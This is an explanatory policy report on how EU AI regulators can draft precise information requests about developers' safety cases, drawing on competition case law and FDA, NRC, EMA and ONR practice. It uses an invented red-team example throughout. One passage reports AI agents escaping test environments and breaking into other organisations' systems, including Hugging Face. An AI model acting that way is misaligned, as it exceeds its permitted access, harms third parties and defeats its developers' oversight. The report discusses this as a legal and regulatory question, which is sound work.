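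The court found that it had not. The Commission had named the products only as examples. It was also unclear which countries the Commission was investigating, because the decision opening the proceedings listed ten "in particular" and the questionnaire added Denmark and Greece.

Timing also counted against the Commission. In earlier cases, the court had accepted less precise reasons for inspections, because inspections come at the start of an investigation, when the Commission knows little. This questionnaire came more than two years after the first inspections and after several rounds of requests. The court held that by then the Commission had enough information to describe its suspicions more precisely.

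The court didn't rule on whether 94 pages were too many. HeidelbergCement had also complained that the request was disproportionate and the deadline too short, but the judges annulled the request solely because its stated reasons were inadequate. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) also notes that the court did not directly fault the Commission for the burden. Regulators therefore can't use this case to work out how many questions they can safely ask. The law firm adds that the Commission lost almost five years after the company sued, and had by then dropped the investigation for lack of conclusive evidence.

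### Does the cement ruling apply to AI?

Much of the court's reasoning in the cement case probably applies to requests under Article 91 of the AI Act. The competition rule in that case required the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a request, specify the information, set a time limit and indicate the penalties. Article 91 uses nearly the same words. The court also relied on the EU institutions' general duty under the treaties to give reasons for their measures, which does not depend on competition law.

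In competition law, stating the purpose means identifying the suspected infringement, but Article 91 refers to "assessing compliance", which suggests that the Commission may check on a developer without suspecting it of anything. The Commission needs a developer's safety documents to form a suspicion, so it would be odd if it could read them only after forming one. It could therefore argue that it need only name the model, the duty and the part of the developer's evidence that it wants to check. A developer could reply that the purpose still has to be precise enough to show why each question is necessary. Both could be right, because a purpose can be precise without alleging an infringement, but the argument remains largely untested.

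Of the two kinds of material in Article 91, the cement ruling bears most directly on additional information, which the Commission must show is necessary. A request for required documents must still state a purpose, but a short statement should be enough. For the file on the invented developer's red-team test, "to check compliance with Article 55" may be enough. For the employees' notes, the Commission should mention the 1% claim and its doubt about how varied the 40 attempts were.

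The point about timing probably matters most for safety cases. A regulator that has just heard about an incident knows little and can reasonably ask broad questions, but once it has read the developer's Model Report and mapped the claims in it, it knows which evidence it doubts, and often why. If its second or third letter is as general as its first, the developer can use the cement ruling to object. Each defeater listed in the review is a reason the regulator can give in the letter.

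Some regulators may worry that giving precise reasons will help a developer write the answer the regulator wants to hear. The ruling partly addresses this concern, since the Commission doesn't have to disclose everything it knows. For example, it can ask for records of the changes between two versions and explain that it doubts whether the test applies to the release version, without revealing that a former employee told it about a particular change.

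### Models that are still in testing

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. The European Commission began investigating both companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

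The doubt comes from Article 2(8) of the amended AI Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point (Springlex, *Article 75*).

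Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, read this as a gap in the law. The New Indian Express quotes their complaint that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have reached a similar reading. The lawmakers want the gap closed, but a developer could use the same reading to refuse to answer.

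The Commission rejects it. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

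The exclusion contains no exception for escapes or for effects on the market, so the Commission needs another argument. It has at least three, some stronger than others.

The Commission could argue that a developer's duties cover a model's whole lifecycle. Under its guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a model's lifecycle begins when its main training run starts. The law firm Freshfields cites two of the Act's recitals for the view that developers of models with systemic risk must assess risks and protect security throughout that lifecycle. But the guidelines are the Commission's reading of the Act, and a court could read it differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, these duties apply once a model qualifies as a general-purpose model, so a developer could argue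 that an unreleased research model does not yet qualify.

The Commission could also use the last sentence of Article 2(8), which keeps testing "in real world conditions" within the Act. An agent that attacks a real company over the internet is arguably operating in such conditions. The developer would reply that it had planned a sealed test and that the escape was an accident. It is hard to predict which side a court would favour.

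The simplest argument is that the exclusion ends when a developer places a model on the market. If the escaped model was already on sale, the developer could not easily rely on the exclusion. A regulator should therefore ask early which models and versions took part in a test, and when each first became available in the EU.

For a model that has never left the laboratory, the critics have the better reading of the text, and the official quoted by Punto Informatico does not seem to disagree. The text is less clear about a company using an unreleased model in its own work. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo examines the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. Internal use is easier to bring under the Act for a system than for a model, because a company puts an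 AI system "into service" when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, and the Act has no equivalent wording for models. The passage Pistillo quotes from SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, is more explicit. It requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models.

The dispute matters less when a developer has released the model and relies on earlier tests to show that it is safe. If the invented developer puts its release version on the EU market and cites the 40 attempts in its Model Report, the Commission can ask about them as evidence of that model's safety. If the developer never releases the model, the Commission has a much weaker claim to the transcripts. It could ask for them in a structured dialogue, but the developer could decline.

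## What should each request in the letter say?

Article 91 requires every letter to state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines, but the Act has no advice on how to write the individual questions. Two American regulators have written such advice for their staff: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear reactors. At both agencies, a manager reads the questions before they go out.

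### The FDA's four elements

The FDA calls a request for additional information a "deficiency". In 1997 Congress told the agency to consider the "least burdensome" way for a company to prove its case, and later amendments limit its requests to the minimum information it needs for its decision. But Lenz (2017), in *FDA Updates “Least Burdensome” Guidance After 17 Years*, wrote that companies sometimes conclude that a request has no bearing on the legal criteria.

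The current advice to reviewers is in the FDA's *Developing and Responding to Deficiencies in Accordance with the Least Burdensome Provisions* (2022), which replaced a version from 2017. It is not binding. A good request has four elements:

1. what the company submitted, with the section or page where that helps
2. the specific problem with it
3. how the problem affects the agency's decision, with a reference to a rule, guidance or standard if a relevant one exists
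4. an explicit request for the information that would solve the problem, and other ways to solve it if there are any.

Reviewers should explain how the missing information affects the decision, even when they can also cite a rule. An AI regulator would depend on that explanation more than the FDA does, because AI regulators have few detailed standards to cite.

In one of the FDA's worked examples, a company wants to sell bone cement that surgeons inject into the spine through screws. The company tested the cement in a cadaver with healthy bone, but it also wants to sell it for patients with osteoporosis. The reviewer points out that cement is more likely to leak in osteoporotic bone, which is more porous, and that leaking cement can press on nerves or block arteries in the lungs. The company can either test the cement on bone or foam blocks and explain why they represent the worst osteoporotic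 case, or stop claiming that the cement suits those patients, which is the option it chooses.

The bone cement request works because the reviewer says exactly what was wrong with the test. If the reviewer had written "please justify your choice of specimen", the company might have just defended its use of healthy bone. The invented AI developer has a similar problem, since it tested one version of its model and wants to release another.

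A company can supply the information, explain why the problem doesn't affect the decision, or supply something else and explain why that is enough. In another example, the FDA asks for a test of how often a device punctures the skin, and the company replies that the old results still apply because it has changed nothing that affects this since an earlier model. An AI developer could make the same argument about test results from an earlier version of its system. The FDA warns that it would not necessarily accept the replies in its examples, and an AI regulator should ask for the change records before accepting this one.

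### The NRC's rules for drafting

NRC reviewers use the agency's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), the first revision of a 2019 internal instruction. Its certification date passed in August 2026, but the NRC does not appear to have replaced it.

Each request has three parts: the regulatory basis, the issue, and the question. The reviewer first cites the rule the applicant has to meet, then names the part of the application that may not meet it and explains why. For missing information, the NRC suggests the wording "The staff is unable to determine X without Y."

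The most useful step in the instruction is to draft the safety evaluation, the document that will explain the agency's findings, before writing any questions. The reviewer leaves "holes" in the draft where information is missing, and the questions should fill those holes. If the reviewer can finish a paragraph without the answer to a question, the question is unnecessary. In the invented case, the reviewer might be unable to finish a sentence that begins "The 40 attempts are relevant to the release version because".

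The reviewer's branch chief normally reads this draft before approving the questions. A project manager then sends the draft questions to the applicant and offers a call to clarify the wording. The applicant may not use a private call to test possible answers on the staff.

For simple facts, the staff can send a shorter request for confirmation. A reviewer who has seen a figure in the company's records asks the company to confirm it formally, usually with a yes or no. Of the 69 requests the NRC issued about operating reactors between April and June 2026, 11 were of this kind, according to its *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026).

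The NRC's model request is weaker than the FDA's in that it doesn't specify how much detail would settle the matter. In its example, the operator of a nuclear plant has left eleven radioactive substances out of its estimate of what might be in the air where workers handle fuel. The reviewer cites the rules, explains the doubt and describes the danger to workers, but asks only for "clarification or additional details, as appropriate".

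Neither agency offers evidence that its format leads to better answers. The main reason to use either format is that each element prevents a foreseeable mistake. Staff also don't always apply such guidance well. The NRC's inspector general audited requests about spent nuclear fuel and found that staff had an inconsistent understanding of how to take risk into account.

### A request in seven parts

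An AI regulator can combine the two formats and add the claim from the safety case. The result is a request with seven parts:

1. The claim affected, in the developer's own words. Otherwise the developer may defend a different claim. Asked vaguely about the 1% figure, it might describe how good its safeguards are in general.

2. What the developer supplied, and where it is in the file. Otherwise the developer may send the same document again. Writing this part also makes the reviewer check that the answer isn't already there.

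3. What is missing. If the reviewer only expresses dissatisfaction with a test, the developer can choose which gap to fill and will probably choose the easiest.

4. Why it matters, meaning the duty that the regulator is checking and the decision that depends on the answer. A developer that doesn't know this can't propose a better way to settle the doubt. It may also challenge the request in court, as HeidelbergCement did after the European Commission gave only vague reasons for its questionnaire.

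5. What would suffice, with acceptable alternatives. This is the closure criterion. Without it the developer has to guess, and the reviewer can keep asking for more. It should describe the information that would let the regulator judge the claim, whatever that information shows. If complete records reveal that the developer rebuilt its safeguards after the test, they have answered the question about versions, although the answer is bad for the developer.

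6. The form of the answer, the date and the person who signs it. Otherwise the reviewer may get a slide when only the logs would do, or an answer from someone who doesn't know the facts. The NRC can require written statements under oath or affirmation. Article 91 has no rule about who must sign and lets lawyers reply, so the AI Office can probably request a particular signatory but not insist on one.

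7. The consequence of no answer. Without one, a developer whose model is already on sale may lose nothing by waiting.

A nuclear applicant has a strong reason to reply, because it can't go ahead without a licence. The NRC's *Denial of application for failure to supply information*, a federal rule, lets the agency deny an application if the applicant doesn't reply within 30 days or another stated time. A late, incomplete or poor reply can also cost the applicant money. The agency is introducing caps on its review fees, and its *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026) lists such replies among the possible reasons for raising a cap. The agency can raise a cap for this reason only if a diligent applicant could have avoided the problem, the agency did not cause it, and it will lead to a substantial delay or much more work.

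Each request can state what the regulator will assume if the developer doesn't answer by the deadline. This takes effect as soon as the deadline passes, whereas a fine may take a long time and an AI regulator may have no licence to withhold. It also fits the way a safety case works, since any gap in the case counts against the developer. The assumption has to follow from the missing information. For example, if the developer doesn't explain what changed between the two versions, the regulator can disregard the 40 attempts as evidence about the release version, but it can't assume that the safeguards are broken.

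### Request 1: the version tested

The drafts below come from a regulator that can limit or delay a release. The section numbers and dates are made up. The legal basis and the fines apply to every question, so they would appear only once, at the top of the letter.

A badly written request about the version might read:

> Please provide further information on the representativeness of your red-team testing, including any relevant differences between model versions, together with all associated documentation.

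A better one would be:

> In section 5.2 of your safety case, you claim that fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts will succeed against the release version of your model. In Annex C, you report that two employees made 40 attempts on an earlier version and that none succeeded. You have not told us what you changed between the two versions, so we cannot tell whether the 40 attempts are evidence about the release version. We need to know this to assess whether you have met your duty to evaluate the model. Forty attempts are too few to establish a rate below 1%, but they may help us decide whether to accept a release to a small group of users while you run a larger test. If you have rebuilt the safeguards since the attempts, we will accept no release until that test is complete. By 12 March, please send your change records for the model, its standing instructions and its misuse filters, from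 the day of the first attempt to the day you finalised the release version. The records will answer this request if they show every change in that period, whether or not the changes support your claim. Please send them as your systems produced them, with a short key to any codes. The engineer in charge of the release version should sign a statement that they are complete. If your records are incomplete, you may instead repeat the 40 attempts on the release version and send us the transcripts. If you decide to release the version you tested, we will not need the records. If we have no answer by 12 March, we will disregard the 40 attempts as evidence about the release version and will accept no release until you have tested it.

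The developer could answer the bad request with one sentence saying, perhaps sincerely, that the two versions are similar in all relevant respects. The word "relevant" lets the developer decide which differences matter, and the reviewer wants to check that judgement. The phrase "all associated documentation" is too broad. It could bring in thousands of pages, and the regulator would struggle to show that they were all necessary.

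The better request asks the developer to send every change to three named parts of the product over a stated period, so the reviewer rather than the developer decides which changes matter. The offer to release the tested version copies the choice in the bone cement example.

The other option, having the two employees repeat their 40 attempts, is less satisfactory because it would show whether the old attacks still fail, but not whether the changes have made new ones possible. The request therefore offers it only in case the change records are incomplete. If the request presented the two options as equal, the regulator might never see those records.

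### Request 2: the attackers' skill and time

A badly written request about the attackers might read:

> Please confirm that your red-team testers were suitably qualified and had sufficient time to complete their work.

A better one would be:

> In section 5.2 of your safety case, you claim that fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts will succeed against the release version of your model. You report in Annex C that two employees made 40 attempts in one week and that none succeeded, but you have not told us how experienced they were at attacking AI models or how long they spent on the attempts. We need this information to judge whether determined outsiders would also have failed, and so whether you have met your duty to evaluate the model. If the testers were inexperienced or had only a few hours, we will be less likely to accept a release to a small group of users while you run a larger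 test. Please send us each tester's job and previous experience of such attacks, without names; the instructions you gave them and a list of the tools and inside information they could use; and the complete logs of their sessions that week, with times, as your systems produced them, including any attempts you did not count among the 40. These will answer the request if we can tell from them how experienced each tester was and how long each attempt took. If you did not keep times, please say so and give us your best estimate, with your reasons. If outside specialists have attacked the release version, you may send the same details about their work instead. Please reply by 12 March and include a statement, signed by the manager who assigned the testers, that the answer is complete. If we have no answer by that date, we will treat the attempts as the work of people without specialist experience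 who had little time.

The bad request asks the developer to confirm that its testers were "suitably qualified", so the developer can just answer "yes". Requests for confirmation suit facts that the reviewer has already seen, such as the number of testers. Whether testers are suitably qualified is a matter of opinion, and the developer may be honestly mistaken. It might consider any good software engineer qualified, while the reviewer has in mind someone who has spent months getting past the safeguards of other models.

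In the better request, the regulator asks for facts and forms its own opinion. It doesn't ask for the testers' names because it needs to know only their experience. It asks about attempts beyond the 40 the developer counted because the developer may have left some out, perhaps for a good reason, and one of those may have succeeded.

A supervisor can check a draft by writing the least helpful answer that would still be true. The bad version of this request could be answered truthfully in one word. NRC branch chiefs do something similar when they consider how an applicant could misinterpret a question. They also check that the questions don't duplicate one another and that the answers aren't already on file. An AI review supervisor will need some technical knowledge to do this well, but someone who hasn't spent weeks with the file may notice an ambiguous word sooner.

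### Putting the requests in order

The FDA puts the most significant requests first and sorts them into three groups. Major deficiencies would prevent approval if the company left them unresolved. Minor deficiencies are easy to fix, but the company still has to fix them to meet the rules. "Additional considerations" are suggestions the company can ignore. Managers also check whether each request is still appropriate alongside the others in the letter.

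In the invented case, the question about the version comes first because, if the developer has rebuilt its safeguards, the other answers matter only for designing the next test. The regulator then asks about the attackers' skill and time, their choice of attempts and the scoring. A missing page number or an undefined abbreviation belongs in a formal letter only if the developer has failed to correct it informally. The FDA tries to settle minor points by phone or email first, and its staff generally shouldn't send a formal letter if only minor points remain. NRC staff can do something similar when they audit a company's records. In an audit that ended in March 2026, on an application from the power company TVA, the NRC settled most of its questions and sent formal requests for the rest. An AI regulator could use a structured dialogue in the same way.

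Grouping questions can shorten the letter further. The session logs in Request 2 would also show how varied the attempts were and what counted as a success, so the regulator should ask for the logs once and list the questions it will use them to answer. The NRC allows several questions under one explanation if they share the same legal basis and issue, and the FDA allows a shared introduction. Each question should still have its own number and closure criterion, because the logs might show clearly that all 40 attempts were rewordings of one attack but leave doubt about how the developer scored them.

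Suggestions need a separate heading, with a statement that the developer doesn't have to reply. A regulator might suggest, for example, that the developer use outside testers next time. If that suggestion appears among the required items, a cautious lawyer will treat it as a demand, because an incomplete answer can lead to a fine. A less cautious developer might treat the real demands as suggestions. The FDA's examples are not always clear about what is required. In one, the reviewer requires a test for particles that come off a coated device, then "recommends" how to count them and which sizes to report. The company can't easily tell whether it may count them differently. The regulator can avoid this by saying that another method is acceptable if the developer explains why it would detect the same problem.

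### Can the developer write to the test?

A developer that knows what would satisfy the regulator can aim for that. Suppose the letter said that 300 attempts with no successes would suffice, which is roughly what it takes to support a success rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer could choose 300 attacks that it already knows its filters catch. It could also run several sets of 300 and send only the best. If the safeguards let 1% of attempts through, and the attempts were independent, a set of 300 would contain no successes about 5% of the time. A developer that ran ten sets would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one set with no successes (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

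So the regulator should be wary of naming a target result, but the objection is much weaker against naming the records that would suffice. A developer that tailors its answer to Request 1 sends a complete list of changes, which is what the regulator wanted. Request 2 sets no minimum for experience or hours, so the developer has no figure to aim at. If the regulator kept its criterion secret, honest developers would have to guess what it wanted, and the regulator could secretly change the criterion if it disliked an answer.

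The FDA often specifies the method without specifying the result. In one example, a company has designed a test for the hormone hCG but has not repeated its measurements often enough to show that they are consistent. The reviewer asks for a new study with as many repeats as the maker of an existing product used, and with enough samples close to the level at which the result changes from negative to positive. In other examples, reviewers ask for the test plan, or for the reasons behind the test conditions and the pass mark.

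NRC staff may also ask for the inputs to an applicant's calculations so that they can do the calculations themselves, even if nothing is missing from the application. Similarly, an AI regulator with the session logs can score the 40 attempts itself, which makes the developer's choice of scoring rule matter much less.

But the developer decides which logs to keep. Once it knows the regulator asks for them, it can try out attacks informally and record only those it expects to fail. The signed statement makes this riskier because the developer can be fined for a misleading answer, though the regulator may never find out that the answer was misleading.

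In another FDA example, a device fails a skin irritation test, and the company tests three more rabbits and passes. The international standard for the test recommends this repeat. If it didn't, the company would appear to have kept testing until it got a good result. Without a similar rule for red-teaming, an AI regulator has to ask for every run and the reason for each repeat.

Raw records also take time to read. NRC staff should request the relevant parts of a report instead of the whole report, and an AI regulator should likewise limit what it requests from large tests. The complete logs of 40 attempts are manageable, but for 40,000 automated attempts, the regulator could first ask for an index of every run and then choose transcripts at random. The developer would have to submit the index before it knew which transcripts the regulator would read.

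If the developer has to run a new test, the regulator has to describe what it wants, or the developer may repeat its old mistakes. The two sides can agree beforehand on which version to test, how experienced the attackers should be, how to score the results, how many attempts to make, and that every attempt will be reported. Outside testers can then choose the attacks without telling the developer in advance.

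## When should questions be open-ended, and how many rounds should there be?

Open-ended questions, which leave the form and content of the answer to the developer, are best for finding problems the regulator doesn't know about. Specific questions ask for a particular fact or record and work best when the regulator already has a doubt to settle. Most reviews need both. Two written rounds are a sensible default, with the open-ended questions in the first.

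### What each kind of question costs

An open-ended question gives the developer a chance to mention things a reviewer wouldn't know to ask about. The developer knows far more about its model than the reviewer does, and its staff may have seen odd behaviour that never got into the safety case.

Open-ended questions can produce too much material or evasive answers, depending on the developer. A cautious developer may send everything it has so that nobody can accuse it of leaving something out, and the reviewer then has to find the few relevant pages. A less candid developer may send its most flattering material, and the regulator will struggle to call that answer incomplete because the question didn't specify what a complete answer should include.

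Specific questions are harder to evade and easier to close than open-ended ones, but the regulator may learn only about the doubts it already had. A developer can answer every question fully and truthfully without mentioning a worse problem that the regulator didn't ask about. Answering many specific questions can also be a heavy burden, as it was for HeidelbergCement when the European Commission sent it a 94-page questionnaire.

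### Starting broad in the invented case

The regulator in the invented case already has five doubts about the 40 red-team attempts. It could add one open-ended question to its first letter, under a heading that marks it as exploratory:

> Which kinds of misuse attempt do you think are most likely to get past the release version's safeguards? Please include any your staff have raised informally and any you decided not to test, with your reasons. Please answer in no more than five pages, and list the documents you relied on but do not send them.

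The page limit restricts how much material the developer sends, and the reviewer can ask for a document from the list later. Asking for untested attacks makes evasion a little harder, because a developer that knows of one would have to leave it out deliberately.

Suppose the developer replies that one engineer was worried about users who split a harmful request across several conversations. The filters examine each conversation separately, so they might miss it. Nobody tested this because the week ran out. The reviewer had doubted that the 40 attempts were varied enough, but had not thought of this attack. The second letter can now ask a specific question:

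> On page 3 of your reply of 12 March, you say that the filters examine each conversation separately. Did any of the 40 attempts spread one request over more than one conversation? Please give the numbers of those attempts, or confirm that there were none.

A formal letter would add the other parts of a request, such as the reason for it and the consequence of not answering. If the developer confirms that there were none, the regulator needs no third question and can add this attack to the larger test that the developer already has to run.

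The regulator should send its specific questions together with the open-ended one. It already knows it needs the change records, and waiting for the open-ended answer before asking for them would waste a round.

A developer may reasonably hesitate to volunteer its weaknesses, because an honest answer exposes it to more questions than an evasive one would. The regulator can reduce this disincentive by treating a weakness the developer discloses as something to test, unless it is serious enough to justify limiting the release immediately.

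### The European Medicines Agency's two lists

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new medicines for the EU, builds its timetable around two lists of questions. According to EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step*, the agency's experts have up to 210 "active" days to work on an application. The count pauses while the company prepares its answers.

| Active days | What the agency does | How long the clock then stops |
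|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 | Two teams assess the evidence separately, and the committee agrees on a single list of questions | Usually three months |
| 121 to 180 | The teams assess the answers, and the committee usually sends a list of outstanding issues | Usually one month |
| 181 to 210 | The committee may hear the company in person, then adopts its opinion | |

The process takes about 330 days, including both stops. The agency has 120 days for its own work in the first stage, 60 in the second and 30 in the third, so it has to do most of its searching at the start. Other experts check both teams' reasoning before the committee adopts the first list, and the company receives one agreed set of questions instead of two that might conflict.

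The hearing, called an oral explanation, usually takes place when the committee still has major objections. The committee must then reach an opinion, by majority if necessary, and publishes the names and reasons of members who disagree. A company can ask for a re-examination, but it covers only the points the company raises and uses only the data the committee already had.

Under EMA guidance, companies should also not include substantial data from new studies in their answers unless the committee asked for it. An AI regulator needs a similar rule, because if a developer answers a question about one version of its model with test results from a newer version, the reviewer has a new case to assess.

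A clock stop works for medicines because the company can't sell the product while the clock is stopped, so it has a reason to answer quickly. An AI regulator that can hold back a release could use one in the same way. Under the EU Code of Practice, the model may already be on sale, in which case stopping the clock would give the developer no reason to hurry. The AI Office would do better to set fixed deadlines and state what it will assume if an answer doesn't arrive.

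### The British nuclear regulator's three levels

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, sorts its questions by how serious they are. It uses three levels when it assesses a reactor design before anyone has a licence to build it, as described in ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024):

- A regulatory query asks for clarification or more information. It doesn't necessarily mean that ONR has found anything wrong.
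- A regulatory observation identifies a potential shortfall that the company must do new work to resolve.
- A regulatory issue identifies a serious shortfall that could stop ONR from accepting the design.

ONR can raise a query to a higher level if the company doesn't answer it satisfactorily, or start at a higher level if the problem is serious enough. For observations and issues, the company has to submit a resolution plan that sets out the work it will do and how long that will take. The company can change its approach later, but the plan still commits it to solving the problem.

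The levels help a company decide where to put its effort. In 2016 Hitachi-GE, which wanted to build a reactor called the UK ABWR, counted 71 observations and two issues. Without the levels, it would have had to work out which two of the 73 could stop the project.

One of the two began as a broad request. In April 2014 ONR and the Environment Agency sent an observation that required Hitachi-GE to "define the source term(s)" for the reactor and justify its figures. A source term describes the radioactive substances in a plant that could expose people or end up in waste or discharges, including the amount and form of each. If it is wrong, the shielding and other protections may be wrong too.

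Hitachi-GE replied in January 2015, on the schedule in its plan. The regulators found the answers inadequate and explained why that spring in meetings, a letter and further technical advice. On 2 June they escalated the matter to a regulatory issue, published as ONR's *Definition and Justification for the Radioactive Source Terms in UK ABWR* (2015). It lists seven faults in the answers. For example, Hitachi-GE had defined an "average" source term that did not cover all the events and operations expected at the plant, and it had no evidence for its figures on fixed contamination. The company had six days to acknowledge the issue and 13 days to agree a new plan with the regulators, including a date for resolving the issue.

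The document also lists what a good answer would contain, and these expectations serve as closure criteria. Some are easy to check. For example, the definition had to cover every operating state and every system expected to contain radioactivity, so a reviewer could go through the plant's systems one by one. Other criteria are vague, such as the requirement that the justification provide "an appropriate degree of robust supporting evidence". Two competent engineers could disagree at length about whether an answer met it.

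According to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue*, ONR closed the source term issue before the other one. ONR (2016) published a 74-page assessment of Hitachi-GE's responses that November. The original observation stayed open longer because it also covered other matters, such as how the design would keep radioactivity low. Almost three years after raising the question, ONR confirmed in *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2017), a letter dated 3 April, that Hitachi-GE had supplied everything promised in its plan.

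The broad request may not have caused the delay, though Hitachi-GE spent about nine months on an answer that failed. The regulators wrote in 2015 that their expectations had not changed since the observation, and that they had already asked for the events that the "average" left out. Hitachi-GE might give a different account. Either way, the regulators could have found the problem with the average months earlier by looking at a partial draft in the autumn of 2014. An AI regulator that asks for a large piece of work should ask for a sample first.

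### What an issues register should record

An issues register lists every question the regulator has raised and its current status. ONR's public register for the UK ABWR gives each observation's title and reference number, with links to the company's plan and the closure letter. For the two regulatory issues, the register links instead to ONR's assessment of the responses, so readers can see why ONR was satisfied.

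A reviewer needs more detail than that. The entry for the attack that the engineer worried about might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and title | 7: requests spread over several conversations |
| Claim affected | Fewer than 1% of serious misuse attempts succeed |
| Reason for doubt | The filters examine each conversation separately |
| Where the doubt came from | The developer's answer to the exploratory question |
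| Level | Observation: the developer may have to run a new test |
| Question sent, and answer due | 19 March; 2 April |
| Closure criterion | The developer lists the attempts that used this method or confirms that there were none |
| Answer | None of the 40 attempts used it (received 1 April) |
| Reviewer's assessment | The answer is complete. The 40 attempts are no evidence about this attack |
| Status and reason | Closed as answered. Issue 9, the new test, now covers this attack |
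| Who approved the closure | Head of the review, 6 April |

The closure criterion is the most important entry, and the reviewer should write it before sending the question. If the regulator changes it later, the register should keep the old wording, the date and the reason. Otherwise the developer can't tell whether the regulator has learned something new or keeps changing its requirements without good reason. When an answer reveals a separate problem, the reviewer should open a new issue instead of expanding the old one.

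The reason for closing an issue also matters, because an issue can be closed without being solved. In August 2014 ONR sent Hitachi-GE an observation about its analysis of how likely accidents were. By July 2015 ONR had escalated this to the second regulatory issue. It closed the observation that September because the new issue covered all the same expectations (*Closure of Regulatory Observation*, 2015). Hitachi-GE still had to do the work, so counting closed observations would have overstated its progress. A register therefore needs at least four reasons for closing: the developer answered, the question stopped mattering, another issue replaced it, or the regulator made its decision without an answer.

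### How much delay do questions cause?

Requests for more information are normal, even where companies have decades of experience with a regulator. Many medical devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) process, which is for devices similar to ones already on sale. MedTech Dive reported that in early 2020 the FDA asked for additional information about 63% of these submissions in the first review cycle. For riskier devices that need a full approval, three in four companies received a major deficiency letter in the first cycle, down from 91% in 2016.

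FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering 3,256 decisions on 510(k) submissions from the 2023 fiscal year. On average, a decision took 141 days, with the file at the FDA for 75 days and back with the company for 66. Submissions averaged 1.67 review cycles. At least a fifth of the files spent no time back with the company, while another fifth spent 152 days or more there. These figures exclude 428 submissions that ended without one of these decisions, including 225 that companies withdrew. The results for 2025 are nearly the same, though the FDA had not yet decided 98 of that year's submissions.

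The FDA reviews new kinds of device through a separate process called De Novo, which may be a better guide to frontier AI. The FDA completed 83 of these reviews for 2023, and they took 270 days on average. The companies had the file for 139 of those days and the FDA had it for 131.

The evidence on nuclear licensing is weaker. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the NRC's requests in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2017). It read the NRC's guidance and some licensing files, and interviewed officials and licence holders. It chose the files and licence holders at random from a sample that included every office that sends requests. The GAO couldn't give a total number of requests because the NRC, which was handling more than 2,500 applications a year, had no full count for the previous five years.

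The licence holders were generally satisfied. Their two common complaints were that they and the NRC had different ideas of what an application should contain, and that staff sometimes departed from the guidance. These views deserve some caution, since the companies would need the NRC's approval again. The GAO made no recommendations and reported that the NRC was already changing its procedures. For example, one office wanted managers to discuss whether a second set of questions on the same topic was necessary before staff sent it.

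The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021), an advocacy group, called on the NRC to modernise its requests and try alternatives to them. The NRC now reports how many requests its offices issue and what it is doing to bring more discipline and management oversight to its reviews. The president has since ordered wider reforms of the NRC, and Clean Air Task Force's *Actions to Address Executive Order 14300* calls the order a "fundamental shift" in federal direction of nuclear licensing. A more flexible licensing route for new reactors, known as Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. It is too early to tell whether either change will lead to fewer questions or only to different ones.

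### Who is to blame for the extra rounds?

Companies complain that regulators never stop asking. Regulators reply that they wouldn't have to ask again if the first submission had been good enough.

The medicines agency has the best evidence for the regulators' side. Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports that in 2022 the clock was stopped for longer, on average, than the agency spent on its assessments. According to Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications*, some companies were applying with very early data and expecting to add more during a long pause. The agency began to refuse extensions, and Pink Sheet's *EMA’s Tougher Stance On Substandard Filings Shows Early Success* found that companies then answered within the agreed time instead of withdrawing their applications. That suggests at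 least some of them had not needed the extra months. But this was an early result, and companies can meet a deadline by giving worse answers.

British nuclear regulators have drawn a similar conclusion. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026), released in May, sets a target of two years for the two steps of assessing a design. The 2024 guidance allowed three years for the same steps, after a year of preparation that the new target doesn't include. To meet the target, ONR and its partners are making it harder to enter the process by asking for a stable design and a full set of documents at the start. They warn that late or poor documents will lengthen the review.

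Stricter entry checks may not reduce the number of rounds, though, because a completeness check can catch a missing report but not a badly designed test. The FDA screens submissions for completeness before it reviews them. In the 2023 fiscal year, 20.5% of 510(k) submissions failed the first check, and a year later only 5.4% did. The average number of review cycles still went from 1.67 to 1.69, which suggests that incomplete files weren't the main cause of further rounds. The comparison is rough because the FDA may have changed its checks between the two years.

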